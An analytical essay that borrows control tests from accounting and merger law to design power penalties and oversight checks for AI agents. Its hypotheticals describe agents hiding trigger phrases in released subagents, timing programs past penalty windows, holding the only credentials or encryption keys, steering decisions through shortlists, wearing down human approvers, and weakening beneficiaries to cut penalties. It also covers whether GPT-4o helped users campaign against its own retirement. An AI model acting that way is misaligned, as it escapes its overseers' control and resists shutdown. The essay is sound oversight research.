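A power to recall a subagent is worth less if it takes a long time to use. IFRS 10, the international standard for group accounts, deals with similar delays, and the Australian Accounting Standards Board's *AASB 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011) incorporates its text. In one set of examples, shareholders can change a company's main policies only at a meeting, and calling one takes at least 30 days. A majority shareholder has power immediately, because nobody else can change the policies sooner. An investor with a contract to take over a majority of the shares in 25 days also has power immediately. An investor whose contract completes in six months does not, because the existing shareholders could change the policies in the meantime.

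By analogy, a recall power should count if the agent can use it before the subagent makes its next important decision. An hour's delay hardly matters if the trading program adjusts its investments once a month, but if the program can send all its money abroad in a second, the money may be gone before the agent can recall the program.

A program may also be easier to steer than it looks. The agent could write it to sell everything and pay a certain supplier whenever a particular phrase appears on a public website. Even without a password or a formal right to give orders, the agent could then direct the money by posting the phrase. This falls within the regulation's "any other means". The agent might also use its $10,000 budget to move the price of a rarely traded share that the program watches, which would give it a small capacity to steer the program.

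To calculate $K$, an overseer has to find the agent's most effective action, and a search that misses the phrase will underestimate $K$. Reading the program's code would help if the program is short. If it is a large neural network, the overseer can't rule out a hidden command even after trying many inputs. An agent's claim to have released a subagent is therefore hard to verify.

### Programs that run on fixed instructions

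For decades, accountants have dealt with something like a released subagent. A bank may set up a company whose only business is to hold a pool of loans, collect the payments and pass them on to investors. The founding documents settle almost every decision in advance, so nobody needs to run the company day to day.

An earlier accounting interpretation, SIC-12, described such companies as running on "autopilot". Under SIC-12, if a party had fixed the company's activities in advance for its own benefit, this was often evidence that the party had exercised control at the start and that its control "is being perpetuated".

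The International Accounting Standards Board took a stricter view in IFRS 10. Under paragraph B51, helping to design a company isn't enough to control it, though it may indicate that the designer had an opportunity to obtain power. Paragraphs B5 to B8 still require accountants to study the company's purpose and design to find out which decisions remain open and who makes them.

In one of the standard's examples, a company buys receivables, which are debts that customers owe. Collecting payments as they fall due takes no judgement. When a customer defaults, an agreement made at the outset automatically transfers the debt to an investor, which decides how to recover the money. Only these decisions significantly affect the company's returns. The investor therefore has power over the company from the start, even though it takes over a debt only after a default. To have control in the full accounting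 sense, it must also gain or lose with the company's results and be able to use its power to affect those gains or losses.

The same method works on software. The designer would look for events that the trading program has no instructions for, such as a stock exchange closing or a regulator freezing the account. If the program would take instructions from the agent in such an event, the agent already has power over it, even before one happens. A capacity test on an ordinary day would miss this and give a $K$ of 0, so the overseer should repeat the test in simulated emergencies.

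If the program has an instruction for every event, or stops when it meets an unfamiliar one, the agent has no decision left to make under this method. Under IFRS 10, writing the program would not by itself give the agent control of it.

### Whether fixing the program should count

The Board gave two main reasons why designing a company isn't enough to establish control. Several parties often negotiate a company's structure, so the result isn't any one party's choice. Someone who helped set up the company may also have no further role in it, and may stop benefiting as soon as it exists.

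The reason about shared design is weak if the agent wrote its subagent alone, and stronger if the firm's staff chose the trading strategy and the agent only turned it into code. The reason about having no further role makes sense in accounting, because investors read a parent's accounts to learn what the parent can use and what it may have to pay, and including assets it can't use would mislead them. But a power penalty is supposed to discourage the agent from putting $2 million behind its chosen strategy, and whether the agent can get the money back matters little to that aim.

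Formal separation can also be less complete than it looks. The International Accounting Standards Board recounts that during the financial crisis that began in 2007, some financial institutions funded investment companies they had set up or promoted, and in some cases took control of them. The law didn't require this, but the institutions wanted to protect their reputations. The Board decided that the risk to a sponsor's reputation isn't power in itself, but that accountants should consider it because it gives the sponsor a reason to obtain power. An overseer could similarly ask whether an agent would have reason to intervene if a subagent it had released got into trouble, and whether the agent still has the access to do so.

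In the D.C. Circuit's *American Gas & Electric Co. v. Securities & Exch. Com'n* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission argued that American Gas was under the "controlling influence" of another company, Bond and Share, because past ties had shaped its personnel and traditions. American Gas objected that this inference contradicted direct evidence about the present. The maker of a released subagent could raise the same objection, but it would have less force because a fixed program can't abandon its instructions the way managers can abandon a tradition.

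For a power penalty, then, fixing a program at creation should count as control, at least to begin with. This applies the capacity test at an earlier date. Just before the launch, the agent could have given the trading program any goal on the designer's list, so $K$ was 1. Releasing the program ended the agent's ability to choose again, but it didn't give the choice to anyone else.

### All the software the agent ever wrote

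The obvious objection is that this rule penalizes an agent for all the software it has ever written. Suppose the research agent also wrote a small function that converts dates between formats, and the firm's payroll system now uses it while paying out $40 million a year. The agent determined how that program works too. If the payroll money counts, the date function adds twenty times as much to the agent's penalty as the trading program does. An agent under such a rule would avoid writing useful software.

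Part of the problem goes away if the penalty compares acting with doing nothing now, because programs launched last year exist in both cases and cancel out. The agent is penalized once, when it launches a program, and not again afterwards. (If the baseline were that the agent had never acted, the old programs would keep counting.) But the penalty at launch has to cover whatever the program does later, including any growth in its account, so the designer needs to limit what that penalty counts.

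The designer could set a time limit and ignore anything that happens more than, say, 90 days after the launch. This limit is easy to check, but the agent can easily avoid it by writing a program that waits 91 days. Armstrong's subagent uses the same trick with a two-turn delay.

Merger law does include time limits, but they mostly exempt temporary influence. Article 3(1) covers only changes of control "on a lasting basis". Under Article 3(5)(a), banks may temporarily hold shares they mean to resell without it counting as a takeover, provided they don't use their votes to steer the company's competitive behaviour. If they use their votes to prepare a sale, they must sell within a year, unless the Commission extends the deadline. The longer influence lasts, the more likely it is to count. That also seems right for a subagent, because a program doesn't become less powerful just by running for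 a long time.

The designer could count only what someone could reasonably have foreseen at launch. Suppose the trading program starts with $50,000, and a forecast gives it a 90% chance of reaching $100,000 and a 10% chance of reaching $20 million. The expected amount is 0.9 × $100,000 + 0.1 × $20 million, or $2.09 million. The agent receives the penalty while it can still decide not to launch the program. The overseer should make the forecast, because an agent that made its own would have a reason not to look too closely at what its programs might do.

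A test of foreseeability alone would still count the payroll system, because anyone could have predicted that payroll software would handle a lot of money. The designer should count only the money whose use depends on the agent's design choices. Any correct date function would result in the same people receiving the same pay, but a different trading strategy would put the $2 million elsewhere. An overseer would still have to check that the date function contains no hidden instructions.

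**Retained benefit.** The designer could count a program only while the agent continues to gain from it. This excludes the date function if the agent received its whole reward on delivery. It includes the subagent in Armstrong's gridworld, which earns the agent's reward by pressing the blue button. But it would exclude the trading program if the agent's reward doesn't depend on the trading results, even though the program would spend the same money and follow the same strategy either way. Continuing benefit is probably better as a reason to examine a program more closely than as a requirement for counting it.

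Of the three limits, foreseeability is the best guide to the size of the penalty, although it requires a good forecast. It also doesn't settle when a program stops being the agent's. Under IFRS 10, no more than one party can control a company, and a parent stops including a subsidiary in its accounts when it loses control. A designer could similarly count a program towards the agent that made it only while nobody else can redirect it. The payroll system would then not count, because the firm's engineers can rewrite the date function whenever they like. Most ordinary software would be excluded for the same reason.

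Under paragraphs B22 and B23 of the Australian Accounting Standards Board's text, the other party's rights give it power only if it has the practical ability to use them, and a lack of necessary information can prevent that. For example, a firm that doesn't know about the trading program can't redirect it, even if the firm legally owns the account.

The handover rule would also give the agent better incentives than a pure capacity test, under which it lowers its penalty by making the program impossible to steer. To lower its penalty under the handover rule, the agent has to give the program to people who understand it and can change it, which a cautious designer would want. The agent could still try to choose someone who does whatever it suggests, so the designer would also have to count influence over people.

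The rule works less well if the firm can stop the program but can't redirect it. The firm then can't direct the $2 million to servers, advertising or charity, so its capacity is 0 and the program still counts towards the agent. But a working stop button could matter more for safety than the ability to choose the program's next goal.

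## Veto rights, tested on processes the agent can block

The capacity test doesn't count the power to block something without redirecting it. EU merger law does, because a shareholder who can only block decisions may still control a company. An AI agent can have the same kind of influence, for instance when nobody can release software without its approval.

### Which vetoes amount to control

The *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice* (2008), which explains how the European Commission interprets the Merger Regulation, describes when a veto gives its holder decisive influence. Under "negative sole control", only one shareholder can block a company's strategic decisions. Typically, this shareholder has half the votes and several others share the rest. Under joint control, two or more shareholders can each block strategic decisions, so they have to agree on how to run the company. In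 both cases, a veto holder can cause a deadlock, which gives the other owners a reason to consider its wishes.

Whether a veto confers joint control depends on which decisions it covers. A veto over the budget, the business plan, major investments or the appointment of senior managers typically does, and one such veto may be enough. A veto over selling or closing the company doesn't confer joint control, because minority investors normally have rights like this to protect their money.

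This distinction makes sense if control means influence over ordinary business. A company needs a budget every year, so someone who can veto it can reject each draft until one funds the factory they want. Someone who can block only a sale has nothing to bargain with until another owner wants to sell.

The European Commission also looks at what a veto covers. A veto over a business plan counts for less if the plan contains only general aims. A veto that applies only to extremely large investments may be closer to ordinary investor protection. But a veto over the choice of technology can help to establish control in a business that depends on technology. The notice is still on the European Commission's *Mergers Notices and Guidelines* page, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists it among current guidance.

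Accountants draw a similar line. Paragraphs B26 to B28 of IFRS 10 define protective rights as rights that concern fundamental changes to a company or apply only in exceptional circumstances. One example is a lender's right to seize assets if the borrower stops paying. A party with only protective rights doesn't have power over the company and can't prevent someone else from having it. Substantive rights can prevent this, even if they only let their holder block decisions. The line isn't easy to apply. The International Accounting Standards Board lists protective rights among the areas where companies had applied the old rules differently, which was one reason it wrote the new standard.

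EU merger law and IFRS 10 differ on whether a substantive veto gives its holder control. Suppose two companies each own half of a third company and must agree on every important decision. Both control it under EU merger law, but neither controls it individually under IFRS 10, because neither can direct it alone. American merger practice can give the same answer as IFRS 10. A letter to staff at the FTC, the US competition agency, cites earlier staff interpretations under which companies that share the right to appoint a director don't control that appointment.

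Neither answer can be copied directly into a power penalty. Scoring a veto holder at zero ignores its ability to bargain, while counting all of the company's resources equates blocking a payment with spending the money.

### An agent that approves software releases

The cases and figures from here on are again new applications of the law.

Suppose a software company can't release anything until an agent approves it. If the agent may refuse for any reason, its veto is like a veto over the business plan, because releasing software is the company's main business. The agent could hold back a release until the company gave it more computing power. But if the agent may refuse only when a release fails a published security test that anyone can rerun, it can't use its veto to bargain like this, so the veto is closer to a protective right.

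It also matters whether someone can overrule the agent. In a joint venture, a parent company with a casting vote would normally have sole control. But the European Commission accepts that control can remain joint if the company may use that vote only after several stages of arbitration and attempts at reconciliation. Similarly, an agent has almost no veto if an engineering director can overrule it within an hour, but a strong one if an appeal takes three weeks.

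The length of the delay gives a rough figure for the penalty. If a release earns $200,000 a week and an appeal takes three weeks, the agent can cost the company $600,000 by refusing. The company might concede up to that much to avoid the delay. If the director can overrule the agent in an hour, the figure is about $1,200.

EU law also contains a precedent for counting less than the whole company. To decide whether a merger is large enough for it to review, the Commission adds up the turnover of the companies involved and their groups. According to the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, negative sole control brings another company's turnover into that total only in exceptional cases. For joint ventures that do count, the Commission usually divides the turnover equally among the companies in control. It says it uses the narrower test because it needs precise, easily verified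 criteria, which a designer calculating a penalty also needs.

Attainable utility should already include whatever the agent could gain by threatening to refuse, but estimating that gain requires predicting whether the company would give in. The delay figure requires only estimates of the release's earnings and how long an appeal takes.

### An agent with the only credentials

An agent may have a veto that nobody intended to give it. Suppose it sets up the account where a company stores its customer records, and nobody else has the password. The company owns the records but can't open them without the agent.

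The European Commission recognises a similar situation among shareholders. A majority shareholder may be a purely financial investor that depends on a minority shareholder's know-how to run the business. The Commission may then find joint control, even though the minority shareholder can be outvoted and no document gives it a veto.

By analogy, if only the agent has a password, that should count as a veto for as long as the company would need to regain access. If the storage provider can verify the owner and reset the password in two days, the agent can cause a two-day delay. If the agent encrypted the records and has the only key, the delay could be permanent, and the designer should count the full value of the records.

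The password may also let the agent change or sell the records. The capacity test covers this ability, which goes beyond a veto. Giving the company's staff a second copy of the password would remove the agent's veto but not this ability. A penalty that counts both would still reward the agent for sharing the password, which is a good incentive because sharing makes the company less dependent on the agent.

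### Why vote shares mislead

An agent might also have one vote among several. Suppose members A, B and C decide which projects a company funds. A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. From the vote counts, B seems almost as powerful as A, and C seems to have almost no power.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often each member's support is necessary. It starts from the winning coalitions, which are the groups with enough votes to pass a proposal:

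| Winning coalition | Votes | Members whose departure would make it lose |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

B and C together have only 50 votes, so nothing passes without A. Each member's index is

$$\beta_i = \frac{c_i}{c_A + c_B + c_C}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of winning coalitions that would lose if member $i$ left. A is necessary three times, and B and C once each. A therefore has 3/5 of the power and the other two have 1/5 each. If the agent is C, it has 1% of the votes and 20% of the power, exactly as much as B.

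Merger law would probably treat A as having negative sole control and the other two as having none. In a related example from the European Commission, a company has three equal shareholders and decides by simple majority. None of them has control, because any two can outvote the third and the majority can change from one decision to the next. The Banzhaf index gives each shareholder a third. A graded measure like this suits a penalty better than a threshold, because an agent could avoid a threshold by staying just below it.

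However, the index can understate a veto. On a committee of ten that requires unanimity, the index gives each member 1/10 of the power, although any one of them can block everything. In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman proposed a better measure for vetoes, the power to prevent action, which is the fraction of winning coalitions that would lose without the member. On the unanimous committee, everyone scores 1. In the example with 50, 49 and 1 votes, A scores 1 and the others score 1/3.

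Both measures count every coalition equally, regardless of who tends to vote together. If C always votes with A, then A can pass anything and B's 49 votes have no effect.

### An agent that sets the options

An agent can also influence a vote without taking part in it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to model how AI could displace people from decision-making. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever anyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. In the funding example, the minimal coalitions are A with B and A with C.

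Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. People can lose influence because fewer of them take part in decisions, because AI systems join the deciding groups, or through agenda control, in which AI systems shape which alternatives people consider. The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of these mechanisms because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

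Suppose an agent cuts forty candidate suppliers to a shortlist of three, and three managers then choose one by majority vote. A supplier can win only if the agent lists it and two managers vote for it, so the agent belongs to every minimal coalition and has a veto over each supplier. An overseer who looks only at the final vote would conclude that the agent has no power, because any two managers form a minimal coalition there.

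An agent that vetoes enough options can in effect make the choice. If the agent lists only one supplier and the managers must pick from the list, the agent has chosen the supplier. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes a simple model with a similar outcome, in which an agent's nudges change how a person values the options until only one is left to select.

According to the Official Journal of the European Union, a shareholder who could already block decisions on their own does not acquire a new kind of control under merger law when they become able to make those decisions on their own. A power penalty should treat that change as an increase, because an agent that chooses the supplier also decides where the money goes. If the managers can reject the shortlist and search for themselves, the agent's power is limited to making them spend time and money on a new search,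 provided they know they need to do one.

To test how much the shortlist matters, an overseer could occasionally show all forty candidates to a second group of managers. If the second group chose someone outside the agent's shortlist in 12 of 20 trials, the shortlist probably affected many decisions. But this measures only the influence the agent has exercised. To estimate how much it could exercise, the overseer would have to submit deliberately skewed shortlists and see how often the managers noticed. RAND was still developing audits based on its model in June 2026, so overseers have little practical experience to draw on.

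### Human vetoes over the agent

Suppose the research agent can propose payments from a $2 million account, but a manager has to approve each one. If the manager would refuse any payment that didn't serve the firm, the agent couldn't use the money for an arbitrary goal, so its penalty should be lower. Attainable utility would reflect this as long as the simulation included a realistic manager, while a penalty based on account balances would need an explicit discount.

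The discount should depend on whether the veto works in practice. Under the European Commission's merger notice, one parent of a joint venture may leave daily management entirely to the other, but it must keep "the real possibility of contesting" the other's decisions. Otherwise the other parent has sole control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the same concern about society as a whole, where people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

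Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. A low override rate is hard to interpret on its own, because the agent may be making good proposals or the manager may not be reading them. An overseer could learn more by submitting test payments that the manager ought to refuse. If the manager approved 40 of 100 test payments, the designer could count 40% of the account, or $800,000, toward the agent's power penalty.

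Even that may be too low, because the agent can choose the kind of payment that managers tend to miss. If the manager approves 90% of improper software invoices, the designer should count $1.8 million. The overseer should also run the tests under normal working conditions, since an agent could wear the manager down with hundreds of requests an hour.

A stop button is a weaker check than approval in advance. If the investment firm may use its button only in an emergency, accountants would probably call it a protective right, which they don't count as reducing anyone else's power. That rule is too strict for a power penalty. If the trading program can move at most $50,000 an hour and the firm would notice and stop a misuse within an hour, the program could misuse about $50,000, not $2 million. But this lower figure applies only to misuse that the firm would recognise, so the designer shouldn't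 use it for a strategy that looks harmless while it moves the whole account.

### Agents that act as safety checks

A penalty on vetoes might discourage an agent from doing useful safety work. If the agent that approves software releases loses reward because it can block them, it has a reason to give up the job, even if it is good at finding dangerous flaws.

Using the agent doing nothing now as the penalty's baseline removes part of this problem. If staff gave the agent its veto, it has the veto whether or not it acts, so refusing a dangerous release doesn't add to its penalty. Deleting everyone else's password would add to it, because that gives the agent a veto it would not otherwise have.

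The same baseline creates a problem if a release can't go ahead without the agent's answer. The agent could block every release by doing nothing, and the penalty would be zero. Releasing the software automatically after a deadline would prevent this but would also let dangerous software through. If the agent hasn't answered within a day, sending the release to a human reviewer would be safer.

Under merger law, the powers that a state uses as a public authority don't count as control if they are limited to protecting the public interest. The European Commission adds that these powers must have neither the aim nor the effect of giving the state decisive influence over the company's activity. If a penalty is based on total holdings, its designer could similarly exempt a veto that the agent may use only on listed safety grounds, with reasons that a person can check.

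The condition about effect matters because an agent could give a safety reason for any refusal. If it blocks 30 releases and independent reviewers find a real danger in only 8, its veto is affecting much more than safety, and the exemption should probably end. Some unnecessary refusals are acceptable, though, since a cautious reviewer will sometimes be wrong.

A fixed list of grounds would also exclude dangers nobody anticipated. To cover these, the designer could let the agent pause any release for 24 hours while a person investigates. At $200,000 a week, that pause would count as about $29,000, compared with $600,000 for the three-week veto. The agent could still raise an unfamiliar concern, but it would have much less bargaining power.

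## Exposure to variable returns, tested on entities that benefit the agent

Decisive influence and veto rights both concern what one party can do to another. Accountants also consider what the first party gets from the relationship, which may help decide whether to count entities that merely benefit the agent, such as its hosting company.

### Why accountants require both power and returns

Under paragraph 7 of the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), an investor controls another company only if it meets three conditions:

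- It has power over the company, meaning that it can direct the activities that significantly affect the company's returns.
- It is exposed, or has rights, to variable returns, which are gains or losses that rise and fall with the company's performance.
- It can use its power to change the size of its own returns.

Returns include dividends, fees, cost savings and access to scarce products. Even fixed interest on a bond is a variable return, because the borrower may fail to pay.

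A small shareholder has returns but no power, while a volunteer who runs a company for somebody else may have power but no returns. A fund manager who earns a fee has both, but fails the third condition if they use the power mainly for the investors. The International Accounting Standards Board distinguishes power from control because treating them as the same would give the wrong answer whenever someone makes decisions on behalf of others. It adds that many parties can receive variable returns from a company, but only one can control it.

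### Fund managers and people who act for others

IFRS 10 calls a fund manager a principal if it uses its power mainly for its own benefit. If it acts mainly for its investors, the standard calls it an "agent", though "delegate" is clearer when AI agents are also being discussed. To decide which it is, accountants look at how much discretion the manager has, what it is paid, how much it has invested in the fund and what rights other people have over it. If a single party can dismiss the manager without giving a reason, the manager is a delegate however large its stake in the fund.

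In one of the standard's examples, a manager with wide discretion receives fees of 1% of the fund's assets, plus 20% of the profits if they reach a set level. The investors can dismiss it only for breach of contract. The manager is a delegate if it has a 2% investment in the fund, but might be a principal if it has a 20% investment. Leaving aside the fee on assets, the manager with the 2% stake gets about 22 cents of each extra dollar of profit (20 cents as its fee and 2% of the remaining 80 cents), while the manager with the 20% stake gets 36 cents. But the manager with the 20% stake is a delegate if an independent board reappoints it every year and could easily hire another.

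The amount invested can be a poor guide to exposure. In another example, a manager holds 35% of an investment vehicle's equity, which funds only a tenth of the assets. So the manager has put in 3.5% of the money but bears 35% of the first losses, and the standard treats the manager as a principal.

An investor must also consider its "de facto agents", the people or companies it can direct to act on its behalf, even without a contract. Candidates include a party that bought its stake with a loan from the investor and a business that can't fund itself without the investor's support. The investor counts its de facto agents' decision rights and exposure to variable returns together with its own. Suppose an AI agent controls 40% of the votes in a company that sells data, and lends a contractor the money to buy another 15%. The loan is a good reason to check whether the agent can tell the contractor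 how to vote, but doesn't prove that it can. If it can, the agent effectively has 55% of the votes.

### Power that brings no return

Apart from the history of GPT-4o, the cases and figures that follow are again new applications.

Suppose an AI agent can move $100 million of a pension fund's money and gets nothing for managing it. Under IFRS 10, the agent would not control the money because it has no exposure to variable returns. That rule works for accounting, but the agent could still send the $100 million elsewhere. A designer should therefore not require an agent to receive returns from an entity before counting that entity toward the power penalty.

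The opposite case, where an entity benefits the agent but nobody can find that the agent has any power over it, is harder. A designer might still want to count the entity. Some commenters on the 2008 draft of IFRS 10 wanted a similar rule for companies that need few decisions after they are set up. Such a rule is also tempting for released subagents, because their makers no longer have power over them.

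### What counts as a return for an AI agent

A return to an AI agent could mean resources that flow back to it, such as money, computing time or passwords. It could also mean reward, or progress toward the agent's goal. The goal may differ from the reward, and a designer would have to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour.

Suppose a charity's agent arranges for wells to be dug. Its reward is the number of wells in the charity's own records, but training has left it with the broader goal of getting wells dug anywhere. It already has all the computing it can use. Whether an entity benefits the agent then depends on the definition:

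| Entity | Sends the agent resources? | Raises its reward? | Advances its goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company that gives it free computing | Yes | No | No |
| Drilling firm that works for the charity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Released program that pays other charities to dig wells | No | No | Yes |
| Government that digs wells on its own initiative | No | No | Yes |

If only resources count as returns, the test misses the released program. The agent wrote the program and chose how it would spend its money, but gets no resources back. The designer also has to decide how much of the hosting company to count. If the company is worth $10 billion and gives the agent $1,000 of computing, counting the whole company is absurd. Counting only the $1,000 is reasonable, but a measure of the agent's own resources should already include that computing.

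Defining returns as reward also misses the program, just as requiring continuing benefit could miss the trading program. This matters less if the agent cares only about reward, because it has no motive to build a program that doesn't raise its reward. It may still launch one because someone asked it to.

If progress toward the goal counts as a return, the test includes the released program, but it also includes the government, which has never dealt with the agent. If the program has $500,000 and the government spends $300 million on wells, the government adds 600 times as much as the program to the agent's total. If a hundred agents had the same goal, each would have the same $300 million counted toward its penalty.

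Comparing acting with doing nothing removes the $300 million, since the government would spend it either way. The remaining problem is entities that the agent affects slightly. If the agent publishes an accurate groundwater map and the government spends another $10 million as a result, the penalty covers the full $10 million, even though the agent can't direct any of it.

### Why the Board rejected a benefit test

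Accountants have tried something close to a benefit test. The older interpretation SIC-12 treated a right to most of a company's benefits, or exposure to most of its risks, as a sign of control. According to the International Accounting Standards Board, sharp numerical lines let companies arrange their affairs to get the accounting result they wanted. Similarly, if a program counts only when more than half its profits return to the AI agent, the agent could write one that returns 49%.

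The Board also objected that measuring risks and rewards is complex and hard to audit, and that the calculation might identify someone other than the party with power. The US Financial Accounting Standards Board had replaced its own quantitative test of this kind with a qualitative one after similar complaints.

In the Board's view, tests based on exposure and on control would usually give the same result, because investors with a lot at stake generally want control. This is the best argument for using benefit as a proxy for control, but it is weaker for AI agents. An investor chooses its exposure and can ask for voting rights before it invests. The charity's agent benefits from the government's wells without negotiating anything, so the benefit is much weaker evidence of its power.

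### The incentive to weaken beneficiaries

A penalty on the wealth of an agent's beneficiaries can also give the agent a reason to harm them. Suppose the penalty is 2 points for every $1 million of a beneficiary's wealth, while each $1 million the drilling firm has gives the agent only 0.5 points through extra wells. If the agent moves its orders to small contractors that the penalty doesn't cover, the drilling firm loses $1 million. The agent loses 0.5 points of reward but avoids 2 points of penalty, for a net gain of 1.5 points.

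Whether this works depends on how the designer adds up the changes. Write $\Delta_j$ for the change in entity $j$'s wealth compared with the agent doing nothing, and include the agent itself as one of the $n$ entities. Three possible penalties are

$$P_{\text{net}} = \lambda\,(\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_n)$$

$$P_{\text{size}} = \lambda\,\left|\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_n\right|$$

$$P_{\text{separate}} = \lambda\,\left(|\Delta_1| + \dots + |\Delta_n|\right)$$

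With $\lambda$ at 2 points per $1 million, they give these results:

| What the agent does | $P_{\text{net}}$ | $P_{\text{size}}$ | $P_{\text{separate}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the drilling firm $1 million | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Costs the drilling firm $1 million and gains $1 million itself | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Under $P_{\text{net}}$, harming the firm earns the agent a bonus. Taking the absolute value of the total removes the bonus, but the agent can still offset its own gain with another entity's loss. Only $P_{\text{separate}}$, which counts each entity's change separately, penalizes both actions.

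But $P_{\text{separate}}$ also penalizes the agent for helping. The charity is the entity that most obviously benefits the agent, since it pays for the agent's computing. If the agent raises $1 million for the charity by writing good grant applications, it receives the same 2-point penalty as if it had cost the charity $1 million. A designer who counts entities because they benefit the agent therefore discourages the agent from helping the people it works for.

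### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

Between August 2025 and early 2026, thousands of people campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to keep GPT-4o in service. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Within days of the protests, OpenAI restored it for paying users.

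On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users restarted their campaign to keep the model. One petition had more than 13,000 signatures by early February (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Another, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), asked OpenAI not to delete the model and to open-source it. Some users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

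The first protest helped keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. Whether this was a return to the model again depends on the definition. OpenAI used computing power to run it, which is a kind of resource. But a model already in service receives reward only if the company trains it further, and nobody has established that GPT-4o had the goal of staying in use.

Users had their own reasons for protesting. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. Wu's larger collection, 61,846 posts up to March 2026, includes complaints that the replacements were inadequate. Both studies used public posts, not private conversations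 with GPT-4o, so they can't show whether the model encouraged anyone to protest.

Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces the most direct evidence on that point, a post by someone who uses the name roon and whom Wu identifies as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Roon had received private messages asking for GPT-4o's return, and he wrote that many were "clearly written by 4o". If he was right, the model wrote part of the campaign for its own restoration. But people who rely on a chatbot to write their messages would naturally use it for these too, so the messages don't show whether the idea came from the users or the model.

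Some evidence from outside the campaign suggests that chatbots can initiate projects. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes chatbot personas, probably originating in GPT-4o, whose users took on projects that seemed out of character for them. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* puts the share of cases with such a project at about 30%. Some of these users saved descriptions of a persona so that it could continue in another model. However, the link to GPT-4o is circumstantial, and these cases involve particular personas, not the campaign as a whole. A reader commenting on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that the users may have believed they were helping fellow sentient beings, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism.

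The model could also have affected the campaign without mentioning its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its deprecation. OpenAI itself had shaped GPT-4o's personality. In a post about an update that had made the model too flattering, OpenAI describes five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launch.

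A benefit test would count the petitioners toward GPT-4o in all of these situations. If each of the 13,000 could spare $100 for the cause, the model's total would rise by $1.3 million, even if it had never asked anyone for anything. IFRS 10 would require evidence that GPT-4o could direct these people before treating them as its de facto agents. Wanting to keep a model is weak evidence of that, since someone who signs a petition for it may still refuse to send money where it suggests.

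OpenAI could have tested the model's part directly by running a thousand simulated conversations in which a user mentions the retirement in passing, and counting how often GPT-4o urged the user to protest. A second thousand conversations about another product's retirement would show whether the model simply encourages people who are upset.

### Benefit as a reason to investigate

IFRS 10 gives returns a smaller role, which works better for a power penalty. Under paragraph B20, a large exposure to a company's results suggests that an investor may have power, because the exposure gives the investor more reason to seek it, but exposure alone doesn't prove it. Accountants must give more weight to signs that the investor can direct the company, such as an ability to choose its managers without a contractual right to do so.

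An overseer could likewise use benefit to decide where to look. Suppose 2,000 organisations dig wells, which advances the goal of the charity's agent. According to its logs, the agent has sent money, messages or software to 15 of them. The overseer would check whether the agent can direct or block any of the 15, and whether it wrote a program that one of them now runs. The overseer would take the government off the list unless the agent had been in contact with it, but would keep the released program because the agent created it. The agent would also have much less reason to weaken the drilling firm, since the firm's wealth would no longer add to the agent's penalty unless the overseer found that the agent had actual power over the firm.

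The overseer should define benefit broadly at this stage, since a false alarm wastes only some time. But this search would still miss the pension fund's $100 million, because the agent managing it gets nothing in return. The overseer has to start from the accounts and passwords the agent can use, whoever benefits from them, to find that kind of power.

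## Presumptions from shared policies, tested on copies

An overseer who checks only the accounts and passwords that one agent can use will miss the money that its copies hold. The research agent can't spend any of the $1 million that the investment firm has spread across twenty other instances. But all twenty-one run the same weights, so if one would choose a plan, the rest may choose it too. Takeover law addresses a similar worry, that shareholders who each own a modest stake may be working together.

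### How takeover law adds shareholders together

When someone gains control of a British public company, the other shareholders get a chance to sell. According to Wedlake Bell's *Navigating the Takeover Code*, a person or group must make a cash offer for all the remaining shares if it reaches 30% of the voting rights, or if it already holds between 30% and 50% and buys more.

Suppose three funds own 12%, 10% and 7% of a company, and the third buys another 2%. Each fund is far below the 30% threshold on its own, but if they are acting in concert, they own 31% between them and have to offer to buy out the other shareholders.

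Under *The Takeover Code* (Takeover Panel, 2023), people act in concert if they cooperate, under "an agreement or understanding (whether formal or informal)", to gain or strengthen control of a company or to defeat someone else's bid. Many of the Code's rules then treat them as one person (Slaughter and May, *A Guide to Takeovers in the United Kingdom*, 2026).

Informal understandings are hard to prove, so the Code lists ten relationships from which the Panel presumes one "unless the contrary is established". Among others, it presumes that these people act in concert:

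- a company and any other company in which it has 30% or more of the equity;
- a company and its directors, together with their close relatives;
- a company and its pension schemes;
- a bidder and its investment adviser.

Until February 2023, the first threshold was lower, at a 20% stake. The Takeover Panel's *Presumptions of the definition of “acting in concert” and related matters* (2022) replaced that test. For closer ties, such as holding a majority of another company's votes, the Code deems the two companies to be acting in concert, with no provision for evidence to the contrary.

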